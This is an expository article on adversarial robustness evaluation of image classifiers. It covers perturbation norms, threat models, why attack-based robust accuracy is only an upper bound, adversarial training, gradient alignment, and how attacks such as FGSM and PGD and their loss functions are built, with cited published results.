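# How adversarial robustness evaluations depend on the family of perturbations used in the attack

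## What a robustness evaluation measures

An adversarial robustness evaluation tests a machine-learning model on inputs altered to make it fail. The evaluator takes ordinary test inputs, looks for a small change to each that causes a wrong answer, and reports the share that the model still gets right. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a very small change to a picture, often invisible to people, can change a classifier's answer. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

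The reported share can depend heavily on which attacks the evaluator uses. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained a published defence on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time on unaltered pictures, 61.8% under AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of four attacks, and about 11% under attacks built for this particular model. Both figures under attack come from only 100 test pictures, but a gap of about fifty points is far too wide to be due to chance. The model and the largest change allowed to any pixel were the same in both tests. Whether this classifier counts as robust depends on how the term is defined.

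### Classifier, loss and input gradient

A computer can represent a colour picture as a list of intensities between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, this is a list x of 3,072 numbers. A classifier computes a score for each class from x and outputs the class with the highest score, C(x). The correct class is y.

The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the model does on one picture, where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is near zero when the model is confidently right and grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, but an attacker can keep them fixed and change the picture to raise it. To find which changes raise the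 loss, the attacker can use the input gradient, ∇ₓL. For each of the 3,072 numbers in the picture, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number alone increased slightly. These rates are exact only in the immediate surroundings of x, and an attack usually has to change the picture more than that.

The perturbation, δ, is the change made to the original picture, x. With pixel noise, the altered picture is x + δ. With a rotation, the plus sign stands for a more complicated operation, as Tramèr and Boneh (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, but the definitions below still apply.

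### How large a change is

To limit a perturbation one has to measure it, and the usual measures are norms. For a list of changes v₁, …, vₙ the p-norm is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

As p grows, the ℓp norm depends more on the largest single change, and at p = ∞ it depends only on that change. By convention, p = 0 counts the changed values. The table gives the size of two changes to a CIFAR-10 image under each norm. The first changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. The second changes a single value from 0 to 1.

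| Norm | What it measures | In words | All values move by 8/255 | One value moves from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values change | specks of dust: few, but each as dark as you like | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of all changes | a fixed amount of ink, in one blot or spread thin | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | a ruler laid between two points, each of them a whole picture | 1.74 | 1 |
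| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | a faint grain over the whole picture | 0.031 | 1 |

(Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels for ℓ0 and not the three colour values separately, which would make the first entry 1,024.)

Which of the two changes is larger depends on the norm. The grain is tiny in ℓ∞ and enormous in ℓ1, while the single speck is large in ℓ∞ and small in ℓ1. The limits commonly used to test CIFAR-10 models, 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2, also permit different changes. The grain just fits the first limit but is more than three times the second. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by only about 2.3/255. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best, and they note that none matches human judgement of similarity perfectly.

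### The evaluator's three choices

Every evaluation of this kind rests on three decisions, which published figures often run together.

A robustness evaluation involves three choices. The first is the perturbation family, which is the kind of change allowed, such as ℓ∞ noise, ℓ2 noise, rotation or fog. The second is the budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed. For noise, the budget limits the norm of the change. For spatial changes, it can be in degrees or pixels. Tramèr and Boneh, for example, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The family and budget together determine the perturbation set S, which contains all the changes the attacker may make. For ℓp noise, S contains every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The third choice is the search method, which is the procedure for finding a harmful change in S.

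Convention has largely settled the first two. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with fixed budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. These thresholds came from earlier work and were chosen so that no allowed change should alter what a picture actually shows. They are still in use. Of the 186 leaderboard entries that *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on, 166 concern ℓ∞ noise and 20 concern ℓ2, so most of what the field knows about robust classifiers is about faint, grainy noise.

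Testing a model at one budget also shows only part of its robustness to one family of perturbations. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats robust accuracy at one budget ε as a point on a curve that plots the share of correct answers against the budget. The true curve cannot rise, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) varies both the family and the budget, with nine types of attack at twenty strengths each.

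Measured robustness depends heavily on how well the attack searches the allowed perturbations. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) tests an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier under ℓ∞ noise. When the perturbation budget doubles from 1/255 to 2/255, accuracy falls from 55.7% to 21.2% under the FAB attack in its heaviest setting, but only from 65.7% to 62.4% under the DAA attack in its lightest setting. An evaluator who ran only the DAA attack in that setting would conclude that the larger budget hardly affects this model's accuracy.

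These choices are part of a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. S specifies the capabilities. The paper recommends assuming that the attacker knows the whole defence, since a defender cannot count on keeping an algorithm secret. The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer, C(x + δ) ≠ y, in an untargeted attack, or a particular wrong class t, C(x + δ) = t, in a targeted one. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a model's accuracy against the best untargeted attack cannot exceed its accuracy against the best targeted attack. Sometimes only one kind of error is of interest, as with malware detectors, whose makers worry much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about the opposite error.

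### Robust accuracy, and why an attack gives an upper bound

With S fixed, "robust" can have an exact meaning. The true robust accuracy is

RA(S) = the share of test pairs (x, y) for which C(x + δ) = y for every δ in S

An input counts as lost if at least one perturbation in S makes the model get it wrong. S normally includes the zero perturbation, so inputs that the model already gets wrong count as lost, and robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. Definitions vary, however. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which studies a classifier that helps align a component of particle accelerators, counts an attack as successful when it changes the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was right.

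For ℓp noise, S contains far too many changes to try every one. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays feasible as the network grows. Random sampling is a poor substitute. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Small families can be checked in full, as Tramèr and Boneh do by trying all the small rotations and shifts.

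Elsewhere the evaluator runs an attack A, which returns one perturbation δ_A for each input, and reports

RA_A(S) = the share of test pairs (x, y) for which C(x + δ_A) = y

If the model answers correctly under every δ in S, it answers correctly under δ_A, but the converse does not hold. So RA_A(S) ≥ RA(S) for any attack, which makes the measured figure an upper bound. An attack can prove that a harmful perturbation exists by finding one, but its failure does not prove that none exists. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes the same gap in terms of loss, defining a model's obscurity to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack achieves.

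A stronger attack can reduce a defence's reported accuracy to zero without any change to the model or the perturbation set. In one case in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the defence's own paper had reported 48.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%. Using 250 iterations reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. The evaluators then switched to a method that starts from a distant misclassified image and works back towards the original, which reduced accuracy to 5%. Repeating that attack a few times on the images still classified correctly reduced it to 0%.

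Another reported accuracy was too high because the attack missed a simple perturbation. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the resulting images apart.

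Some gaps are narrower. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, a model by Carmon and colleagues has between 59.54% and 66.63% accuracy under the four component attacks, and 59.53% when a picture is counted as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. Such agreement is reassuring, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes an AutoAttack score as an upper bound on robustness because stronger attacks may yet be discovered. Mathematical proofs that no change in S fools the model on given inputs can supply a lower bound, though Croce and colleagues find that such proofs often understate robustness considerably.

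The inequality also requires every perturbation counted as a success to lie in S. The first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues did not meet this condition. Their program ran several attacks in a row and measured the change at each stage from the previous stage's output, so the total change after k stages could reach k times 8/255. A figure obtained this way does not bound the true figure, because it may be lower. For the corrected version, they saved the altered images to disk and checked them with a separate program. This section opened with the corrected figures. Both used the same set, so the difference between 62% and 11% comes entirely from the search. The lower figure is a much better estimate, but it is still only an upper bound.

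### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training makes the search for harmful perturbations a part of training. Mądry and colleagues write it as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over pictures and their correct classes. Someone has to choose S before anything else can happen. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: among the allowed changes to this picture, find the one that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's: choose parameters that keep even that loss low. In practice the two alternate. The training program takes a batch of pictures, searches for a harmful perturbation of each against the model as it stands, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures, and starts again with the adjusted model.

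Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, to explain why training on the worst point found should help even though that point moves as the model changes. If the loss function is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, a parameter step that lowers the loss at that maximum also lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not quite meet these conditions, and the search finds only approximate maxima. They treat the theorem as motivation and rely on experiments to show that the method works.

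If training made the loss small for every δ in S, no attack confined to S could fool the model. But training never computes the maximum loss over S. It uses the perturbation returned by a search, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the signs of the input gradient, or projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a series of smaller steps that stay within the budget. Training therefore lowers E[ L(θ, x + δ_A, y) ], where δ_A is the perturbation the search returns. The model may still be vulnerable to perturbations outside S, or to perturbations in S that the search missed.

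If the search used in training is weak, the model learns to do well on the perturbations that the search reaches, while harmful ones remain elsewhere in the set S. A test with the same search misses them too, so it overestimates the model's robustness. A stronger search over S finds them and refutes the claim that the model is robust to perturbations in S.

The perturbation set S may also be the wrong one. Even if the search is flawless and the claim about S is true, a picture rotated by ten degrees may still fool the model, because rotation changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255 and so falls outside S. To find this failure, the evaluator has to try a different set, not search S harder. Carlini and colleagues insist that such a finding, though useful, does not break a defence that never claimed to cover the new kind of change.

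Each new family of perturbations needs its own search method, which may be weak. Low accuracy shows that the model is vulnerable, since the evaluator can inspect the perturbations that caused the errors. High accuracy alone doesn't show that the model is robust to that family, because the search may have missed perturbations that would cause errors.

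## How closely a perturbation follows the gradient, and how to measure it

An attack that relies on the input gradient can miss harmful perturbations that point away from it. To find out whether a test covers these, an evaluator needs a measure of how closely a perturbation follows the gradient. The usual one is the cosine of the angle between them. If g is the input gradient ∇ₓL at the unaltered picture, then

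cos(δ, g) = (δ · g) / (‖δ‖₂ ‖g‖₂)

where δ · g multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The cosine is 1 when the perturbation points the same way as the gradient, 0 when the two are perpendicular (orthogonal), and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A perturbation with a large cosine is gradient-aligned, whatever procedure found it.

A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about δ · g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This product equals ‖δ‖₂ ‖g‖₂ cos(δ, g). The budget limits ‖δ‖₂ and the model fixes ‖g‖₂, so the attacker can improve only the cosine. This linear approximation fails where the loss curves within the budget.

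Whether a cosine counts as large depends on the number of input dimensions, d. The cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.0026 for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular, but on ImageNet it is almost forty times the typical magnitude for random directions.

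### A linear example

Suppose a classifier with 10,000 inputs computes a score w · x + b and gives the right answer when the score is positive. Every weight in w is either 0.01 or −0.01, so w has length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. The score for one picture is 0.5. Lowering the score raises the loss, so the input gradient points opposite to w.

Suppose an attacker moves every input by 0.01 against the sign of its weight. The perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.01 but an ℓ2 norm of 1. It lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, from 0.5 to −0.5, which flips the answer.

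This perturbation has a cosine of 1, which is more than the attacker needs. The score falls by the length times the cosine, so any perturbation of length 1 flips the answer if its cosine exceeds 0.5. If every input moves by exactly 0.01, the attacker has to get more than 7,500 of the 10,000 signs right. Choosing the signs at random gets about 5,000 right, give or take 50. A random direction has a typical cosine of 0.01, a fiftieth of the threshold, and the chance that it exceeds 0.5 is below one in 10⁵⁰⁰. In practice, random sampling will never find a flip, even though a single gradient calculation is enough to find one.

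The entries of a real network's gradient differ in size, so a step along their signs is not perfectly aligned with the gradient. If the entries followed a bell curve centered at zero, the cosine similarity between the step and the gradient would be about 0.8.

Trained networks show the same gap between random and chosen directions. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a network on each pair of CIFAR-10 classes and found a small adversarial perturbation for most images. They also tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image, up to ten times as long as the adversarial one, and most did not change the network's answer. Training on random noise did little to remove the vulnerability and reduced accuracy considerably.

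### An attacker with only some directions to choose from

Many attacks fall between a perfectly aligned step and pure noise. Noise biased towards an attack direction, for example, can have any cosine in between. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analysed one such case, in which the attacker looks for the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. The attacker is unrestricted when m = d and can only scale a single random direction when m = 1. The ℓ2 distance needed to change the classifier's answer is about √(d/m) times what an unrestricted attacker needs.

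In the linear case the reason is simple. A random m-dimensional subspace contains about √(m/d) of the length of w. The attacker's best move is to follow that part of w, and along it the score falls more slowly by the same factor. For the example above, where the shortest distance is 0.5, this gives:

| Dimensions open to the attacker, m | Factor √(d/m) | ℓ2 distance needed | Average change per input |
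|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |

(The last column is the distance divided by √10,000.)

An attacker who loses 99% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long. The last row is a rougher estimate than the others because the cosine of a single random direction varies a lot. Half of all random directions require a distance of more than 74. With m = 100, the distance varies by only about 7%.

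For a non-linear classifier, the law requires smooth and nearly flat boundaries between the predicted class and each class near enough to matter. Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature of a boundary, κ, by the largest ball that touches the boundary from either side without crossing it. They take the point where the ball has to be smallest, and κ is 1 divided by that ball's radius. If r is the shortest distance to the boundary, the condition is

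κ r ≤ (0.2/ζ) (m/d)

where ζ is a constant close to 1 for large m and much larger for m = 1. With high probability, the true factor then lies between about 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m), again up to constants close to 1 when m is large. A linear boundary has κ = 0 and meets the condition automatically. If the boundary in the example were curved, the case m = 100 would require a radius of at least 250, which is 500 times the distance from the picture to the boundary. The case m = 1 is more than a hundred times stricter still.

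Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four networks with no adversarial training or other defense, two small ones and two larger ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. For subspaces down to a hundredth of the full dimension, the average distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. They drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries instead of measuring κ, which is hard to do in so many dimensions. In these slices, the boundaries looked almost flat except where several classes meet. A few slices can miss a sharp bend elsewhere, so the close match between predicted and measured distances is better evidence of flatness.

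The law also helps to explain a demonstration in the same paper. The attackers could change a picture only by adding shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", in any combination of strengths. This restricted them to a subspace with one dimension for every 228 in the full image space. They still found a perturbation too faint to see that made a network classify the picture as "pineapple".

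The exponent changes for other norms. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, found that the success of PGD under an ℓp budget ε depends on ε(m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p is greater than 1. For ℓ2 this is the square-root law. For ℓ∞, q is 1, so a restriction increases the required ε far more. In the linear example, an attacker who can change only 100 of the 10,000 inputs has to move each one 100 times as far, by 0.5 instead of 0.005.

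### Counting harmful directions

Robust accuracy gives no idea of how many harmful perturbations a picture has. Researchers have tried to count them in two ways.

The older approach looks for many perturbations at right angles to one another that each cause an error. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this search under the name gradient-aligned adversarial subspace. It also proved that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of α or more with the gradient, because the squares of their cosines add up to at most 1. In the linear example, perturbations of length 1 need a cosine of 0.5 to reach the boundary, so at most four perpendicular ones can do so. At length 2, the required cosine drops to 0.25 and the limit rises to sixteen. The count therefore depends on the budget as well as the model, so two models are comparable only at the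 same budget.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) extended the search to ℓ∞ noise and applied it to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They took 500 correctly classified pictures and looked for up to 100 harmful directions around each. With ordinary training, they found more than 50 for 30% of the pictures. When a picture has 50 such directions, a linear approximation of the loss implies that each one raises it by only about 14% as much as a full step along the signs of the gradient. A perturbation can therefore be harmful even when it is only weakly aligned with the gradient.

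They also tested a version of the network trained on single-step attacks. At budgets of 10/256 and above, the search found no harmful directions for about 80% of pictures and 90 or more for most of the rest. The search tries only directions aligned with the gradient, and single-step training can leave a gradient that misleads the attacker, so the zeros don't establish robustness. For a third version, trained partly on perturbations computed from other networks, the search found many harmful directions for only a small fraction of pictures.

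The counts themselves are also open to objection, because the program clips any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1 before passing the picture to the model. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) checked 100 sample pictures and found that no pair of perturbations was still perpendicular after clipping. The number of vectors found is then no longer the dimension of the space they span. This criticism concerns the original method, but Tramèr and colleagues also clip their attacked images, so their counts are probably better read as rough comparisons between models than as dimensions.

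A more direct test removes some directions from the perturbations and measures how often the attack still succeeds. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) calculates a subspace from the structure of the network at each input. Removing that subspace from the perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%. The harmful part of these perturbations was therefore concentrated in a few directions.

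The second way of counting, adversarial sparsity, does not require perpendicular perturbations. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2022) define it by how far an attacker has to turn from a random direction to find a harmful one. For ℓ2 noise, they pick a random direction and allow only perturbations of full length within some angle of it. They widen the angle until PGD finds an error, then average that angle over 100 random starts. A larger average means harmful perturbations are rarer.

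In the linear example, every perturbation of length 1 within 60 degrees of the gradient flips the answer. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it has to turn about 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians, toward the gradient to flip the answer.

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Olivier and Raj measured an angle of 0.18 radians (about 10 degrees) for an undefended network and 0.515 to 0.590 radians (30 to 34 degrees) for adversarially trained ones. For ℓ∞ noise, they started from a random pattern of plus and minus signs and counted how many values the attacker must be free to change. The count was about 57 of the 3,072 values for the undefended network and between 202 and 277 for the adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training had made harmful perturbations much rarer, even on images where an attack can still succeed.

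Among the adversarially trained models, however, those with higher robust accuracy did not consistently have higher sparsity. The model with the best ℓ∞ robust accuracy, 65.8%, had the lowest sparsity, 202, while a model with 47.2% had the highest, 277. Olivier and Raj suggest that this is a selection effect, because they measure sparsity only on images that remain vulnerable. If better training first protects the images with few harmful perturbations, the remaining images have more of them, and average sparsity falls.

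Sparsity can also distinguish defences with a small effect from defences with none. Compressing images with JPEG before classifying them left 0% accuracy under a strong attack and did not increase ℓ2 sparsity. But it raised ℓ∞ sparsity from 57 to 81, which suggests that it removes some harmful ℓ∞ perturbations. Like robust accuracy, sparsity is overestimated if PGD misses a harmful perturbation.

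### Gradient-free searches can produce aligned perturbations

An attack that never computes a gradient can still produce a perturbation aligned with the gradient. The shortest perturbation that reaches a linear boundary is parallel to the weight vector, as *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) shows in a short lemma. Its length is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector, or 0.5 in the example.

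Some attacks use only the model's answers. They start from a distant misclassified picture and move it toward the clean picture while keeping the answer wrong. In the linear example, a perturbation of length ℓ can flip the answer only if its cosine with the gradient is at least 0.5/ℓ. The cosine is therefore at least 0.5 at length 1, at least 0.83 at length 0.6, and exactly 1 at length 0.5. The better such an attack works, the more closely its perturbation follows the gradient, even though the attack never uses the gradient. With a curved boundary, the shortest perturbation follows the gradient of the score difference at the point where it meets the boundary, which may differ from the gradient at the clean picture.

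PGD can also produce a perturbation that aligns poorly with the initial gradient, because it computes a new gradient at every step and the gradient can change direction as the picture changes. Tramèr and colleagues compared single-step and multi-step perturbations on Inception v3 and found an average cosine of 0.13 between them, an angle of about 83 degrees. That is far above chance for pictures with some 268,000 values, but the two perturbations still point in very different directions. For the version trained on single-step perturbations, the cosine was only 0.02. A single-step perturbation follows only the signs of the gradient's entries, so these figures measure alignment with the initial gradient indirectly.

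Alignment also depends on which model's gradient one uses. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found cosines close to 0 between the gradients of different image classifiers. A perturbation that exactly follows one model's gradient can therefore be almost perpendicular to another's, but it may still cause the second model to make errors. Perturbations that Tramèr and colleagues computed on Inception v4 raised the error rate of the ordinary Inception v3 from 22.0% on unaltered images to 43.8%.

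To test whether a model resists perturbations that do not follow its gradient, an evaluator therefore has to measure the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient, because an attack labeled "gradient-free" can still produce perturbations that follow it.

### What adversarial training does to the gradient

Adversarial training changes the gradient that all these cosines refer to. Repeatedly changing a picture to raise a network's score for another class produces a grainy version of the original if the network is ordinary, but something that looks like the other class if it was adversarially trained. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients, where "aligned" refers to what people see, not to the cosine between a perturbation and the gradient.

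Defences other than adversarial training can also produce such gradients. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found them in networks with randomized smoothing, which averages a network's scores over many noisy copies of the picture. A network can also have such gradients without being very robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found them in networks that were trained against very small perturbations and were not highly robust.

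*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes the effect to robustness against changes that lead away from realistic pictures, which fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. If a model's scores barely react to such changes, its gradient has to point mostly along changes that keep a picture realistic. Ordinary training doesn't constrain the gradient in this way. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.

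Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, measured this effect as the cosine between the gradient and the direction from an image to its nearest neighbour in the closest wrong class. That neighbour is unknown for real photographs, so they approximated it with a generative network. Adversarial training with PGD raised the cosine on all six of their datasets, including from 0.008 to 0.041 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.075 to 0.181 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

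The cosine did not fully predict robustness, though. On MNIST, the researchers also trained a network with a direct reward for alignment, which raised the cosine to 0.592. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.325, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, was enough to fool this network on half of the test images. The PGD-trained network had less than a third of the alignment, but fooling it on half of the images took a budget of 0.554.

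Part of the difference may come from the length of the gradient, which a cosine does not measure. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that the gradients of robust ImageNet models concentrate on the edges of objects and are up to a hundred times smaller than those of ordinary models. They then trained a network without attacks, only keeping its gradients small on unaltered images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, it reached 51.6% robust accuracy, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training. With gradients this small, even a perfectly aligned perturbation raises the loss much less, as long as the loss is roughly linear within the budget.

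## How untargeted attacks are built, from predictable to random

Some attacks always produce the same perturbation of a given picture, while others produce a new one on every run. The literature has no standard measure of this predictability. It can mean that someone who knows the model, the picture and the attack's rule could work out the perturbation beforehand, or that they could predict the model's wrong answer. Anyone who knows the perturbation can find the wrong answer by running the model on the altered picture, at least if the model itself isn't random. But the wrong answer can be predictable even when the perturbation isn't. For example, an attack with a random starting point may alter the same picture of a cat differently each time, and the model may still answer "dog" every time.

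Predictability also differs from gradient alignment, the cosine between a perturbation and the input gradient:

| Attack | Does it follow this picture's gradient? | Can one foretell the perturbation? |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, a single step along the signs of the gradient | Yes | Yes, with access to the model |
| PGD with random starts and random target classes | It uses gradients at every step, but the result may align poorly with the first one | Only in part |
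| A fixed brightness shift, or a universal perturbation | The attacker doesn't compute it from this picture's gradient | Yes, even without the model, once one knows the fixed change |
| Random noise | No | No |

A universal perturbation is a single change that the attacker prepares once and then adds to every picture. It can still line up with the gradient if the gradients at different pictures have a direction in common. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, work out how much overlap this takes for a classifier with two classes. Let s be the average squared cosine between a fixed direction and the gradients at all inputs of one class. No squared cosine exceeds 1, so if too many were small, the average could not reach s. It follows that for any α below √s, at least 1 − (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of the inputs have a cosine of α or more in size.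 If s is 0.5, at least a third of them have a cosine of 0.5 or more. (Their attacker may still choose the sign and length of the step for each input, which is slightly more freedom than a truly fixed change allows.)

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) note in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that, for a linear classifier, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is the same for every input of a class, so FGSM produces a universal perturbation for each class.

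### From one step to many

FGSM follows from the linear approximation of the loss. The attacker wants to make δ · g as large as possible, where g is the input gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget, entry i of the perturbation can contribute at most ε|gᵢ|, and it does so when it has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best step is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the approximate loss by ε‖g‖₁. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the same rule from the duality of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms. Under an ℓ2 budget the best step is ε g/‖g‖₂, which has a cosine of exactly 1 with the gradient. Neither formula contains anything random.

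On a real network, the approximation may fail for steps well within the budget. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Random Directional Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, show a picture of a frog that a network classifies correctly with 99.9% confidence. An FGSM step of 0.05 lowers the confidence to 90.3%, but a step of 0.2 in the same direction raises it to 97.6%. Even at 0.3, when the noise visibly distorts the picture, the network still classifies it as a frog.

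Luo and colleagues respond with an attack that starts from the gradient direction, then rotates a random subset of the perturbation's entries by random angles. It keeps the first rotation that lowers the model's confidence in the correct class. On one image where FGSM failed, this attack succeeded in a direction 36.1 degrees from the FGSM step, a cosine of about 0.81. A perturbation can therefore be hard to predict and still follow the gradient fairly closely. They found that the angle varied widely across many images, with no clear pattern.

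PGD deals with the same problem by computing the gradient again after every small step. For an ℓ∞ budget it works like this:

1. Start at a random point x⁰ in the perturbation set around the original picture x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture xᵗ.
3. Move every value by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip every value so that it lies within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
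5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In one line, with Π for the clipping in step 4,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

A common choice is α = 2/255 with ε = 8/255. Twenty such steps could move a value five times as far as ε allows, so clipping is needed to keep the value within range. The extra steps also let the attack change direction, since a value that begins at one edge of its range needs eight steps to reach the other.

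Without the random start, this is the basic iterative method, which is as predictable as FGSM. A further variant, MI-FGSM, adds momentum. It keeps a running total m of past gradients and steps along the signs of the total:

m ← μm + ∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖₁

When μ = 0, gradients from earlier steps drop out of the update, and the attack reduces to the basic iterative method. Momentum adds no randomness, but it keeps the direction steadier from step to step, which helps the attack get past small bumps in the loss.

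### Which loss the attack raises

An untargeted attacker has to choose a quantity for the gradient to raise. Let z be the list of class scores, with z_y the score of the right class. The usual choice is the cross-entropy from training:

L_CE = −log( e^(z_y) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ) )

The trouble with cross-entropy is that it depends on how large the scores are. A defender can multiply all scores by ten without changing a single answer, and the loss of a confidently correct model then shrinks to almost nothing. Carlini and Wagner proposed the margin between the best wrong class and the right one, which avoids the exponentials:

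L_margin = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y

It is positive exactly when the model is wrong. The difference of logits ratio (DLR), which came with AutoAttack, also removes the dependence on scale by dividing the margin by the gap between the largest and the third-largest score:

L_DLR = (max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here is what the three losses give for a three-class model that ranks the classes the same way each time, with the right class on top:

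| Scores (right class first) | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06, 0.04, 0.01 | 1.075 | −0.02 | −0.4 |
| 6, 4, 1 | 0.133 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 60, 40, 10 | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.4 |

In the last row, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the cross-entropy to zero, and the gradient is no longer reliable. In the first row, swapping the top two scores would change the model's answer but raise the cross-entropy only from 1.075 to 1.095, so the loss gives little indication of the attack's progress.

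Both problems occur in published defences. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) attacked 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness. They used Auto-PGD, a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A network by Mustafa and colleagues had unusually large scores. Its accuracy was 19.12% when the attack used the cross-entropy loss and 0.10% when it used the margin loss. A network by Jin and Rinard had scores that were all close to zero. Its accuracy was 52.33% under cross-entropy, 47.78% under the margin loss and 21.33% under DLR.

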